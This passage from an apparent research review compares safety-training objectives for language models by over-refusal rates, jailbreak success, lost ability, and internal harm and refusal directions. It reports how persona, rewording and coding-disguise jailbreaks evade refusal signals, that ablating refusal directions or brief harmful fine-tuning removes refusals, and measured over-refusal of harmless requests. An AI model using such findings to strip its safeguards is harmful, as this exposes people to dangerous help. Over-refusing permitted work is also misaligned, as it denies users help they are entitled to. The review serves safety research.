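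In Gemma's ORPO model, steering away from refusal reduced over-refusal of harmless questions from 31.6% to 20.4%. Attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 45.0%. In Qwen after SFT, the same approach reduced over-refusal from 63.6% to 44.0% but raised attack success from 31.2% to 39.6%. Steering a single attention head didn't work in either of the models tested.

#### What the MMLU scores can show

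The unsteered models' MMLU scores give a rough idea of each objective's cost. Ranges show repeated measurements at a steering strength of zero.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.5–55.0% | 41.0–43.0% | 45.0–48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5–59.0% | 64.5% | 49.5–57.0% |

SFT scored higher than ORPO for each model, but most of the gaps are too small to trust. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, and Qwen's ORPO model scored 49.5% in one measurement and 57.0% in another. Llama's scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The table omits the starting models' scores, so it can't show how much ability any objective removed.

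Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of the three objectives simultaneously spreads refusal across many components, keeps safety separate from ability, and allows small, targeted corrections. The behavioural results support the narrower conclusion that adding either reasoning or preference pairs with more safety data works better than plain SFT.

### Safety lost during ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task can weaken its refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared how much safety models lose this way under six objectives. They fine-tuned models that already had safety training, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity advice.

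Three of the objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The others modify SFT:

- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt, then uses the marker again when the model responds.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an explicit request for some undesirable behaviour, such as faulty logic, to half of the training prompts. The hope is that the model will connect the behaviour with the request and not show it otherwise.
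- **KL-regularized fine-tuning** penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

Every run trained a small set of added weights at the same learning rate, for 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. Up to 50,000 tokens, attack success hardly differed between objectives. From about 200,000 tokens, it rose most steeply for SFT and DPO and was lowest for ORPO. Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, results clustered mainly by model at 25,000 tokens and increasingly by objective at 400,000.

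The objectives rank differently when ability is considered along with safety. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K training, Llama with ORPO solved 60.0% of the problems and had an attack success rate of 8.7%. With inoculation prompting, it solved 73.5% and had an attack success rate of 9.3%. ORPO's 0.6-point safety advantage is negligible next to its 13.5-point deficit in mathematics, so Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest inoculation prompting as a practical default.

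Their averages across all training lengths give less support to either method. The table shows mean attack success for Llama with 95% intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 12.4 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
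| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |
| KL-regularized | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 11.0 ± 1.7% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | 11.7 ± 1.7% |

Outside GSM8K, all the intervals overlap. On GSM8K, KL regularization has the highest average, though the paper presents it as one of the safer choices. SFT has a lower average than inoculation prompting there. The averages include short runs in which the objectives barely differed, so they can hide differences that appear in longer runs. Still, the averages don't support a general ranking.

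The printed formulas raise another doubt. The paper gives the DPO loss without the reference model, as −log σ(β · [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)]). Suppose the starting model gives a good mathematical answer a log-probability of −50 and an unsafe rejected response −150. With β = 0.1, the printed loss would start at about 0.00005, leaving almost nothing to learn, whereas the standard DPO loss always starts at 0.693. If the code follows the printed formula, the results are for a method other than DPO. The KL penalty also has a minus sign, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. However, the KL models were stable in another test, which suggests that the sign is a misprint.

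That test measured how often models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Endorsement rose after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but didn't measurably change with ORPO or KL regularization. Inoculation prompting therefore seems to preserve refusals without preventing broader changes in how a model presents itself.

The data was not fully matched here either. The rejected responses for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, which gave ORPO safety information that SFT lacked, as may also have happened in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. This study also has no test of over-refusal, so some of ORPO's resistance to attacks could come from refusing more readily.

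### When every preference method gets the same safety data

ORPO looks worse when the other methods are trained on the same safety examples. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started with LLaMA-7B after SFT on everyday instructions, then trained it with each of four methods on the same mixture of instruction and safety data. Besides DPO and ORPO, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable.

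The table shows harmful compliance on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the training data, and from two other datasets. The last two columns show how often a judge model rated responses to difficult everyday instructions at least as factual as a reference answer, or at least as concise.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Factual | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
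| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% | 75.8% | 56.5% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 82.7% | 31.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 58.7% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% | 83.9% | 44.0% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% | 77.1% | 57.4% |

All four methods did fairly well on prompts like those in training, but ORPO and KTO did much worse on the other two sets of prompts. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss may be responsible. DPO improved factual accuracy but made answers much longer, while PPO changed both measures little.

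In a second model, Qwen2, which was tested without PPO, KTO was safest and ORPO was again the worst of the preference methods on all three sets. The ranking of DPO and KTO therefore depends on the model, but ORPO generalized poorly in both. The SFT baseline had no safety data, so its high rates are not evidence against using SFT to teach refusals.

False refusals stayed below 3% for every LLaMA model in the table, but the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, far from the refusal boundary, so this is weak evidence about over-refusal near it. According to the training details, Janiak and colleagues kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that level. The strength of the KL penalty therefore partly determined how much PPO over-refused.

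Other studies of how DPO affects borderline requests conflict. Lemofouet and colleagues saw fewer false refusals in Hausa after DPO. However, *Suan* (2026), which proposes a replacement for DPO, reports "catastrophic over-refusal" from DPO and a variant called SafeDPO across eight models. In one example, both methods led a model to refuse a question about making a harmless virtual virus for teaching.

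### Refusing questions that an image can't answer

Models also need to decline questions they lack the evidence to answer. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three vision-language models to do this, using SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO (a preference method that needs no reference model). The 900 test questions were harmless but impossible to answer from the picture. The table shows how many each model refused without added instructions.

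| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

ORPO behaved much like SFT, as expected if the SFT term dominates its loss. DPO had a small effect on one model and a very large effect on another. Up to 33.2% of a model's responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer, so a high refusal rate didn't always mean clean refusals. A phrase search would count many of these mixed responses as refusals.

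Suresh and colleagues found no clear loss of ability. Accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, and every interval included zero. No trained model refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, but those requests are too easy to reveal over-refusal near the boundary. The results also can't show how models trained with these objectives would respond to harmful requests.

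### The safety tax

The cost in ability is often larger for reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) gave this cost its name after safety training on direct refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.64 points in another model, LIMO. Training on SafeChain, whose examples include reasoning, generally cost less but also restored less safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance J from the model before safety training, θ₀, to the model after it, θ:

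tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the term to refusals of harmless requests. It is better to report lost reasoning ability and these refusals separately, because either can increase without the other.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. It cites earlier work in which RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. But the size of the tax varies too much for safety training alone to explain it. For instance, when Jia and colleagues used SFT on STAR-1, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points.

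How closely the training responses match the model's own way of writing may explain much of this variation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote existing safety examples to resemble what the target model would produce. Compared with ordinary SFT on the originals, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for a direct-refusal dataset and by 21.2% for the R1-ACT dataset, while maintaining safety. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from their own distribution. Changing the training data can therefore reduce the loss of reasoning ability without replacing SFT.

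### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, which suggests that it should disturb existing abilities less. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested this on science questions with two on-policy methods, which train on the model's current responses, and two methods that use fixed responses. One method of each kind also learned from bad examples. The on-policy methods, with or without bad examples, reached the same accuracy with less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

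A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 18% of the time, correctly in style B 2% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can make the model always right while keeping the two styles in proportion, at 90% and 10%, which gives a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.2) = 1.6. SFT on a teacher that always answers correctly in style B also makes the model always right, but only in style B, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.02) = 3.9.

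*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, SFT on a teacher's style causes forgetting even when every example is correct, while reinforcement learning does not. In most experiments, SFT also causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on mathematics moved a 1.5-billion-parameter model furthest from its starting point and lowered its scores on other reasoning tests. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, largely preserved those scores. In preliminary tests on legal data, *CapTrack* (2026) found that GRPO lowered abilities by about 4% on average, about as much as DPO and less than unconstrained SFT.

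The source of the training responses may matter more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT also caused less forgetting when it used responses produced by reinforcement learning. KL divergence explained only part of the difference, with a correlation with forgetting of 0.52. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forgetting under SFT depends on how well the teacher suits the student. Examples from a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The smaller Qwen3 model even scored higher than the reinforcement learning models on graduate-level science questions.

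Two papers dispute the general claim. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual KL penalty applies only to prompts from the current task. The penalty protects earlier abilities only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones, so a penalty measured on mathematics problems may do little to preserve refusals.

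Most of these experiments measured abilities, not refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which does address safety, trained models on tasks such as mathematics and coding with rewards for checkable answers, and reports that their safeguards held on five adversarial benchmarks. It also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning weakened safeguards. None of the matched comparisons above tested SFT and reinforcement learning on the same safety data while measuring over-refusal, harmful compliance and ability together.

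### Gains and costs by objective

A dash means that these comparisons provide no usable figure. They include no test of constitutional methods.

| Objective | Harmful requests | Over-refusal of borderline requests | Ability and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Attack success of 35–48% on WildJailbreak (Nguyen and colleagues) | 36–62% | About 15 points of reasoning lost with direct refusals (*Safety Tax*), much less with better-matched data |
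| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 37–45% on WildJailbreak | 1–43% | Longer responses; effect on MMLU unclear |
| ORPO | 3–22% on WildJailbreak, possibly with more safety data; weakest of four methods on unfamiliar prompts (Janiak and colleagues) | 32–34% | 13.5 points lower on GSM8K than inoculation prompting (Vennemeyer and colleagues) |
| DPO | Low harmful compliance in LLaMA-7B, less so in Qwen2 | Conflicting results | Better factual accuracy, but much longer answers |
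| PPO | Low harmful compliance in LLaMA-7B | – | Little change in factual accuracy or conciseness |
| KTO | Best in Qwen2, third of four in LLaMA-7B | – | Better factual accuracy, somewhat longer answers |
| SimPO | – | – | No detectable change on MMMU |
| GRPO | – | – | Less forgetting than SFT in most tests |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.3% attack success after 800,000 tokens of mathematics | – | 73.5% on GSM8K, but more endorsement of dark personality traits |
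| Conditional fine-tuning | Averages similar to SFT's | – | – |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Highest average attack success on GSM8K | – | Smaller gains on the task, no measurable personality drift |

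## Whether training changes harm recognition or only the response

Two models can refuse the same requests for different reasons. The score-and-threshold model can represent these reasons, but it needs another term, because Kwon's experiment showed that alarming wording can also cause refusals:

log-odds of refusal = k · s(x) + a · w(x) − b

In the new term, w(x) measures how alarming the wording of request x is, and a sets how strongly the wording affects refusal. The harm score s(x), k and b keep their earlier meanings.

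### Three hypotheses

Under the response-only hypothesis, training changes b, which makes the model more or less likely to refuse without changing the harm scores s(x). Under the recognition hypothesis, training changes how the model represents harm, so s(x) itself changes. Under the link hypothesis, the harm scores stay the same, but training changes k or a, so the same score has more or less effect on the response.

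The table applies each hypothesis to two borderline requests, using invented numbers. One request is harmful but calmly worded (w = 0.1), and the other is harmless but alarmingly worded (w = 0.9). At the start, k = 5, a = 3 and b = 4.

| What training changes | Harmful, calm: harm score | Harmful, calm: refused | Harmless, alarming: harm score | Harmless, alarming: refused | Rise in log-odds if the harm score rises by 0.1 |
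|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 33% | 0.4 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Response only (b = 2) | 0.6 | 79% | 0.4 | 94% | 0.5 |
| Recognition (new scores) | 0.9 | 69% | 0.1 | 31% | 0.5 |
| Link (k = 10, a = 0, b = 5) | 0.6 | 73% | 0.4 | 27% | 1.0 |

Changing harm recognition and changing the link between recognition and refusal produce almost the same refusal rates here, but measurements inside the model should differ between the two.

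| Hypothesis | Harm probes | Directions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | Same scores as before | Activations shift towards or away from refusal by a similar amount for every request | Threshold shift |
| Recognition | Different scores for requests whose responses changed | The harm direction turns, or requests move along it | Better or worse discrimination |
| Link | Same scores as before | The harm direction stays, but steering along it has more or less effect on refusal | Better or worse discrimination, or a sharper boundary |

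The hypotheses are also compatible, and different ones may hold for different objectives. Zhao and colleagues showed that the harm signal largely survives fine-tuning that makes a model accept harmful requests. It's less clear what happens to the signal in training meant to make a model safer.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

The best-known evidence that training changes only the output comes from toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small early model that continues text and has no training as an assistant. They looked at its feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Such a block adds up the contributions of many neurons:

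output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = f(qᵢ · h)

The activation h determines neuron i's activity mᵢ through the neuron's key vector qᵢ and a fixed function f. The neuron then adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the activation. The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors promote swear words and insults.

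They then applied DPO to pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the weights hardly changed, with every set keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. These vectors became less active because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations out of the regions that trigger them. Making just seven toxic neurons more sensitive raised the score to 0.458.

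Tiny changes can have this effect because they add up. Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons. If every neuron's contribution shifts by 0.01 in the same direction, the total shift is about 41. If the shifts have random signs, the total is typically 0.64.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) later corrected part of this account. The team repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models, then tested how much of its effect came from the toxic neurons. In the original models, they set each of the 256 most toxic neurons to its average activity after DPO and left everything else unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this change should have removed most of the toxicity.

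| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO and the others contributed more, so the improvement was the difference between two large opposing effects. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups together reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model, and exceeded it in GPT-2 and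 Mistral. This result is partly due to selection, because the groups left out every neuron whose contribution to toxicity DPO had increased.

The correction concerns where DPO acts, but both studies agree that the weights barely change and that the capacity for toxic text survives, which fits the response-only hypothesis. However, both measured toxicity in the text the models wrote. Refusal also depends on how a model judges someone else's request, which neither study tested. Small weight changes also don't show that harm scores stayed the same, since shifts that add up to less toxic text could equally add up to different scores.

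### What carries over from the base model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question by comparing the base model Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT-only version and Meta's finished Instruct model. A direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three. When applied to the Instruct model, probes trained on the base model classified statements about as well as probes trained on the Instruct model itself, with differences of −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points on six datasets. Steering a trained model with the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering it with its own.

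Refusal directions transferred much less. The researchers computed a direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They ablated it on harmful requests to reduce refusals and added it on harmless requests to cause them. The table shows the share of 100 requests of each kind that the model refused.

| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful refused, direction ablated | Harmless refused, direction added |
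|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21% | 1% |
| | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | None | 99% | 1% |
| | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | None | 98% | 0% |
| | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| | Base | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction had almost no effect when used either to remove refusals or to cause them. The SFT result is more mixed, because the base direction couldn't remove refusals but made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

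The base direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests in a model that refused only 21% of the harmful ones, so it can't mainly capture refusal. It may capture harm, or the subject and vocabulary of the requests. If it captures harm, the SFT result would suggest that training caused an existing signal to affect refusal, as the link hypothesis predicts. But the same signal should then have worked in the Instruct model. The researchers also chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction, so directions could differ simply because they come from different places in a model.

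The truthfulness result makes it plausible that harm recognition also survives post-training, and probes can detect harm in base models. But the truthfulness result can't establish that harm recognition survives, because developers train models directly on which requests are harmful and much less on facts such as whether a city is in France.

### Small weight changes that separate requests

Some of the strongest evidence that safety training reorganizes a model's activations comes from an artificial language. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built each request from a task and an object, because neither is harmful alone. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are safe. They replaced the words with abstract symbols and trained small models to carry out the tasks. They then taught the models to answer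 every unsafe combination with a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal.

They used three methods: SFT, DPO, and a form of unlearning that adds a push against the unwanted response to ordinary SFT. To see whether the activations formed clusters, they computed the following for each request:

τ = (distance from the average unsafe activation) − (distance from the average safe activation)

A safe request should have a positive τ and an unsafe one a negative τ. All three methods separated the two groups, especially in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning did so more than SFT. Similar clusters appeared in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B when they were given 500 safe and unsafe requests in ordinary English.

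#### How the null space comes in

The weight changes behind these clusters were small. Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training, W, from the weights after it, and found that the output of the difference, ΔW, lay mostly in the null space of Wᵀ, which contains the directions in which W produces no output. ΔW also responded mainly to unsafe requests.

A layer with two inputs shows why this creates clusters. Suppose the first number in each activation stands for the topic and the second for harm. The original weights W keep the topic and discard the harm, turning (topic, harm) into (topic, 0) and leaving the second output direction unused. Training adds a ΔW that turns (topic, harm) into (0, 0.5 · harm).

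| Request | Input | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |

After training, the layer's outputs separate the two requests, and the output for the harmless one is unchanged. But the layer's input already contained the information about harm, and training only let that information affect the output. New clusters in a late layer are therefore compatible with both the link hypothesis and the recognition hypothesis.

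The researchers also scaled the weight change as W + α · ΔW. Raising α above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks while maintaining its performance on safe inputs. When Kasliwal and colleagues scaled a weight difference in Gemma 3 4B, over-refusal rose steeply, so the first result may not hold for requests in natural language.

#### Harm clusters or response clusters

The clusters seem to partly reflect the model's upcoming response. The researchers averaged activations from the last token of the request into the output, where the model is already preparing or writing its answer. In the artificial language, every unsafe request also had the same target response. This could explain why one direction came to account for 62% of the unsafe cluster's total spread by their measure, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Labunets's analysis of repeated first tokens predicts this kind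 of concentration.

The third feature is that the activations for jailbreaks resembled those for safe requests. Jain and colleagues infer that the model processes jailbreaks as if they were safe. But this part of the analysis included only successful jailbreaks. Because the model answered all of them, their activations would also resemble those for safe requests if the clusters reflected whether the model answered or refused. Including unsuccessful jailbreaks or harmless requests that the model refused would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

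### Alignment as an estimate of divergence

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, offer a mathematical reason for the separation. A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The total variation distance is a simple example:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all y

Suppose 90% of the responses in one collection are refusals, compared with 20% in another. The refusal rates differ by 0.7, and so do the answer rates, so the total variation distance is ½ · (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. This distance also determines how accurately anyone could tell the collections apart, with larger distances making it easier. If a response is equally likely to come from either collection, guessing the first for every refusal and the second for every answer is right (1 + 0.7)/2 = 85% of the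 time.

Haldar and colleagues treat the preferred and rejected examples in safety data as two distributions. They prove that training on common alignment losses amounts to estimating a divergence between these distributions. In their analysis, the KTO loss corresponds to the total variation distance, and binary classifier optimization corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. DPO corresponds to a different divergence.

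In compliance–refusal data, the preferred response is a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it is harmless. If half the requests are harmful, refusals make up half of the preferred responses and half of the rejected ones. The type of response alone therefore doesn't show whether it was preferred, and the total variation distance between the preferred and rejected response types is 0. When the type of request is also included, the distance is 1, because each combination of request and response types is either always preferred or always rejected. A model can separate preferred from rejected examples only by responding differently to harmful and harmless requests.

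Haldar and colleagues report that such data produce a wider separation and safer models than standard preference data. Models with a wider separation also resisted attacks better. This agrees with the evidence from SFT and DPO that training needs both harmless and harmful requests.

The theory doesn't settle which hypothesis is right, because it requires only that the model's responses depend on whether a request is harmful. A model could meet that requirement by learning a new representation of harm or by using one from pretraining. The separation should also correlate with resistance to attack if it measured refusal, since a model that refuses more attacks will have more activations on the refusing side.

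### When separation reflects the coming refusal

A stronger refusal signal can widen the gap between the clusters of activations for harmful and harmless requests, even if the model's representation of harm stays the same. Suppose the clusters' averages differ by 1 along a harm direction and by 0.5 along a refusal direction at right angles to it. The distance between the averages is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1. If training raises the refusal difference to 5 and leaves the harm difference at 1, the distance becomes √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1, more than four times as large.

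This matters most in late layers. It could help explain why the TARS model has a wider margin, and why Nguyen and colleagues found different refusal directions and circuits after SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO. Checking which cluster a model's mistakes fall in, as Zhao and colleagues did, can show whether the cluster reflects harm or the response the model is about to give.

### From SFT to reinforcement learning in OLMo 2

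Researchers can't tell from a finished model which stage of training created its refusal direction, so Labunets compared five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, the versions after SFT, after DPO and after a first round of reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. At each checkpoint, he estimated a refusal direction from 60 harmful requests and measured how many refusals disappeared when he ablated it.

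The base model rarely refused, and ablating its refusal direction changed almost nothing. The other four versions refused nearly all the requests. A working refusal direction already existed after SFT and stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the later stages. Its length and stable rank also changed little. But ablating the direction removed far fewer refusals after SFT than after DPO or reinforcement learning.

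The refusal geometry therefore looked much the same, but the effect of an intervention changed. Du and colleagues found a similar difference in Llama: ablating the native direction removed far fewer refusals from the SFT model than from the Instruct model. This agreement is only suggestive, because the SFT model came from a different developer and isn't an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model.

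DPO and reinforcement learning may have made refusals depend more on the direction, as in the link hypothesis, or they may have lowered the model's overall tendency to refuse. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 10 after SFT and 4 after DPO, so both models refuse at least 98% of the time. If ablating the direction lowers the log-odds by 6 in each, the SFT model still refuses 98% of the time, but the DPO model refuses only 12% of the time. The direction has the same influence in both models, and the refusal rates differ only because the SFT model started with higher log-odds. Measuring log-odds instead of counting refusals would distinguish these explanations.

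The comparison also can't show which objective caused the difference because, as Labunets notes, the stages differed in data and optimization history too. All 60 requests came from AdvBench, and their overt wording makes them unlike most borderline requests.

The checkpoints show why a stable direction or probe is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. The model may have started or stopped using the information that a probe detects. Recognition can also change without changing the probe's accuracy. A probe that separates bomb-making from baking 99% of the time before and after training has almost no room to improve, but training may still have changed how the probe ranks borderline requests.

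### Training harm recognition and refusal together

Unlike the training discussed so far, *HARC* deliberately tries to change the connection between harm recognition and refusal. It builds on the observation that jailbreaks can affect a model's internal signals for harm and refusal separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful prompts that gave the model a persona activated the harm direction but not the refusal direction. An attack that repeatedly reworded the request activated the refusal direction but not the harm direction, and one that disguised the request as a coding task suppressed both. In the first two cases, harm became detectable again while the model was writing its response, but too late to stop it.

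HARC therefore trains the two signals on the request and on the response. For a request, it takes the cosine p_harm between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harm direction, and the cosine p_ref between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are:

L_harmful = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

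The margin m is the level that both signals should reach on a harmful request. With m = 0.3, for example, a persona prompt with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.05 has a loss of 0 for p_harm and 0.25 for p_ref, so the loss pushes only the refusal signal up. On a harmless request, the loss pushes both signals down to zero or below.

The same kind of loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the response, with directions found from responses. The full loss is a weighted sum:

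L = λ₁ · L_request + λ₂ · L_response + λ₃ · L_KL + λ₄ · L_SFT

L_KL penalizes departures from the original model on harmless requests and has the largest weight. L_SFT is the standard SFT loss on refusals. Training can rotate the directions, so the method recomputes them every 200 steps and blends the new ones with the old.

#### Results

The table shows the average success rate of four attacks, over-refusal on XSTest and CoCoNot, and the average of five ability scores. The d′ values are rough because they combine attacks with XSTest and count every unsuccessful attack as a refusal.

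| Model | Training | Attack success | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Ability | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 0.668 | 1.4 |
| | SFT | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 0.647 | 1.7 |
| | DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 0.645 | 1.5 |
| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 0.670 | 3.1 |
| | HARC and DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 19.5% | 0.660 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 0.714 | 1.0 |
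| | SFT | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 0.630 | 1.1 |
| | DPO | 32.4% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 0.703 | 1.4 |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 0.717 | 3.1 |
| | HARC and DPO | 26.0% | 5.7% | 9.4% | 0.711 | 2.2 |

SFT and DPO mostly moved the threshold towards refusal. HARC made both models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, without a measurable loss of ability. Adding DPO helped Llama further but almost doubled the success rate of attacks on Qwen, another case of the same preference method having opposite effects on two model families.

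The comparison with SFT is the most informative, because SFT and HARC used the same requests, whereas DPO used a different dataset. But HARC also had the KL penalty, which the SFT baseline lacked and which may explain some of the difference in over-refusal. The penalty can't easily explain all of it, because penalizing departures from the original models would tend to preserve their errors, and HARC refused fewer XSTest questions than those models did.

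#### What HARC changes inside the model

After HARC training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the targeted layers and the layers after them. This suggests a stronger link between the two signals, but a model could satisfy the loss with two unconnected mechanisms, because the loss trains each signal separately to be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones. The loss also directly raises the harm signal when it is too low, and persona and rewording attacks moved closer to ordinary harmful requests along both directions. HARC therefore probably changes recognition as well as the link.

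Results on the coding attack support the idea that HARC mainly builds on recognition the model already has. The attack's activations were nearly at right angles to both directions, which left little for the loss to strengthen. In Llama, HARC reduced the coding attack's success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0%, but reduced the rewording attack's from 47.0% to 6.0%. SFT on the same data raised the coding attack's success rate to 45.5%. HARC worked better against the coding attack in Llama-3.1-70B, where it reduced the success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and held the other three attacks below 1%.

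The change is also easy to reverse. *HARC* reports that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection. It suggests that a method confined to two directions leaves less to undo than one that reshapes activations more broadly. The paper doesn't test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

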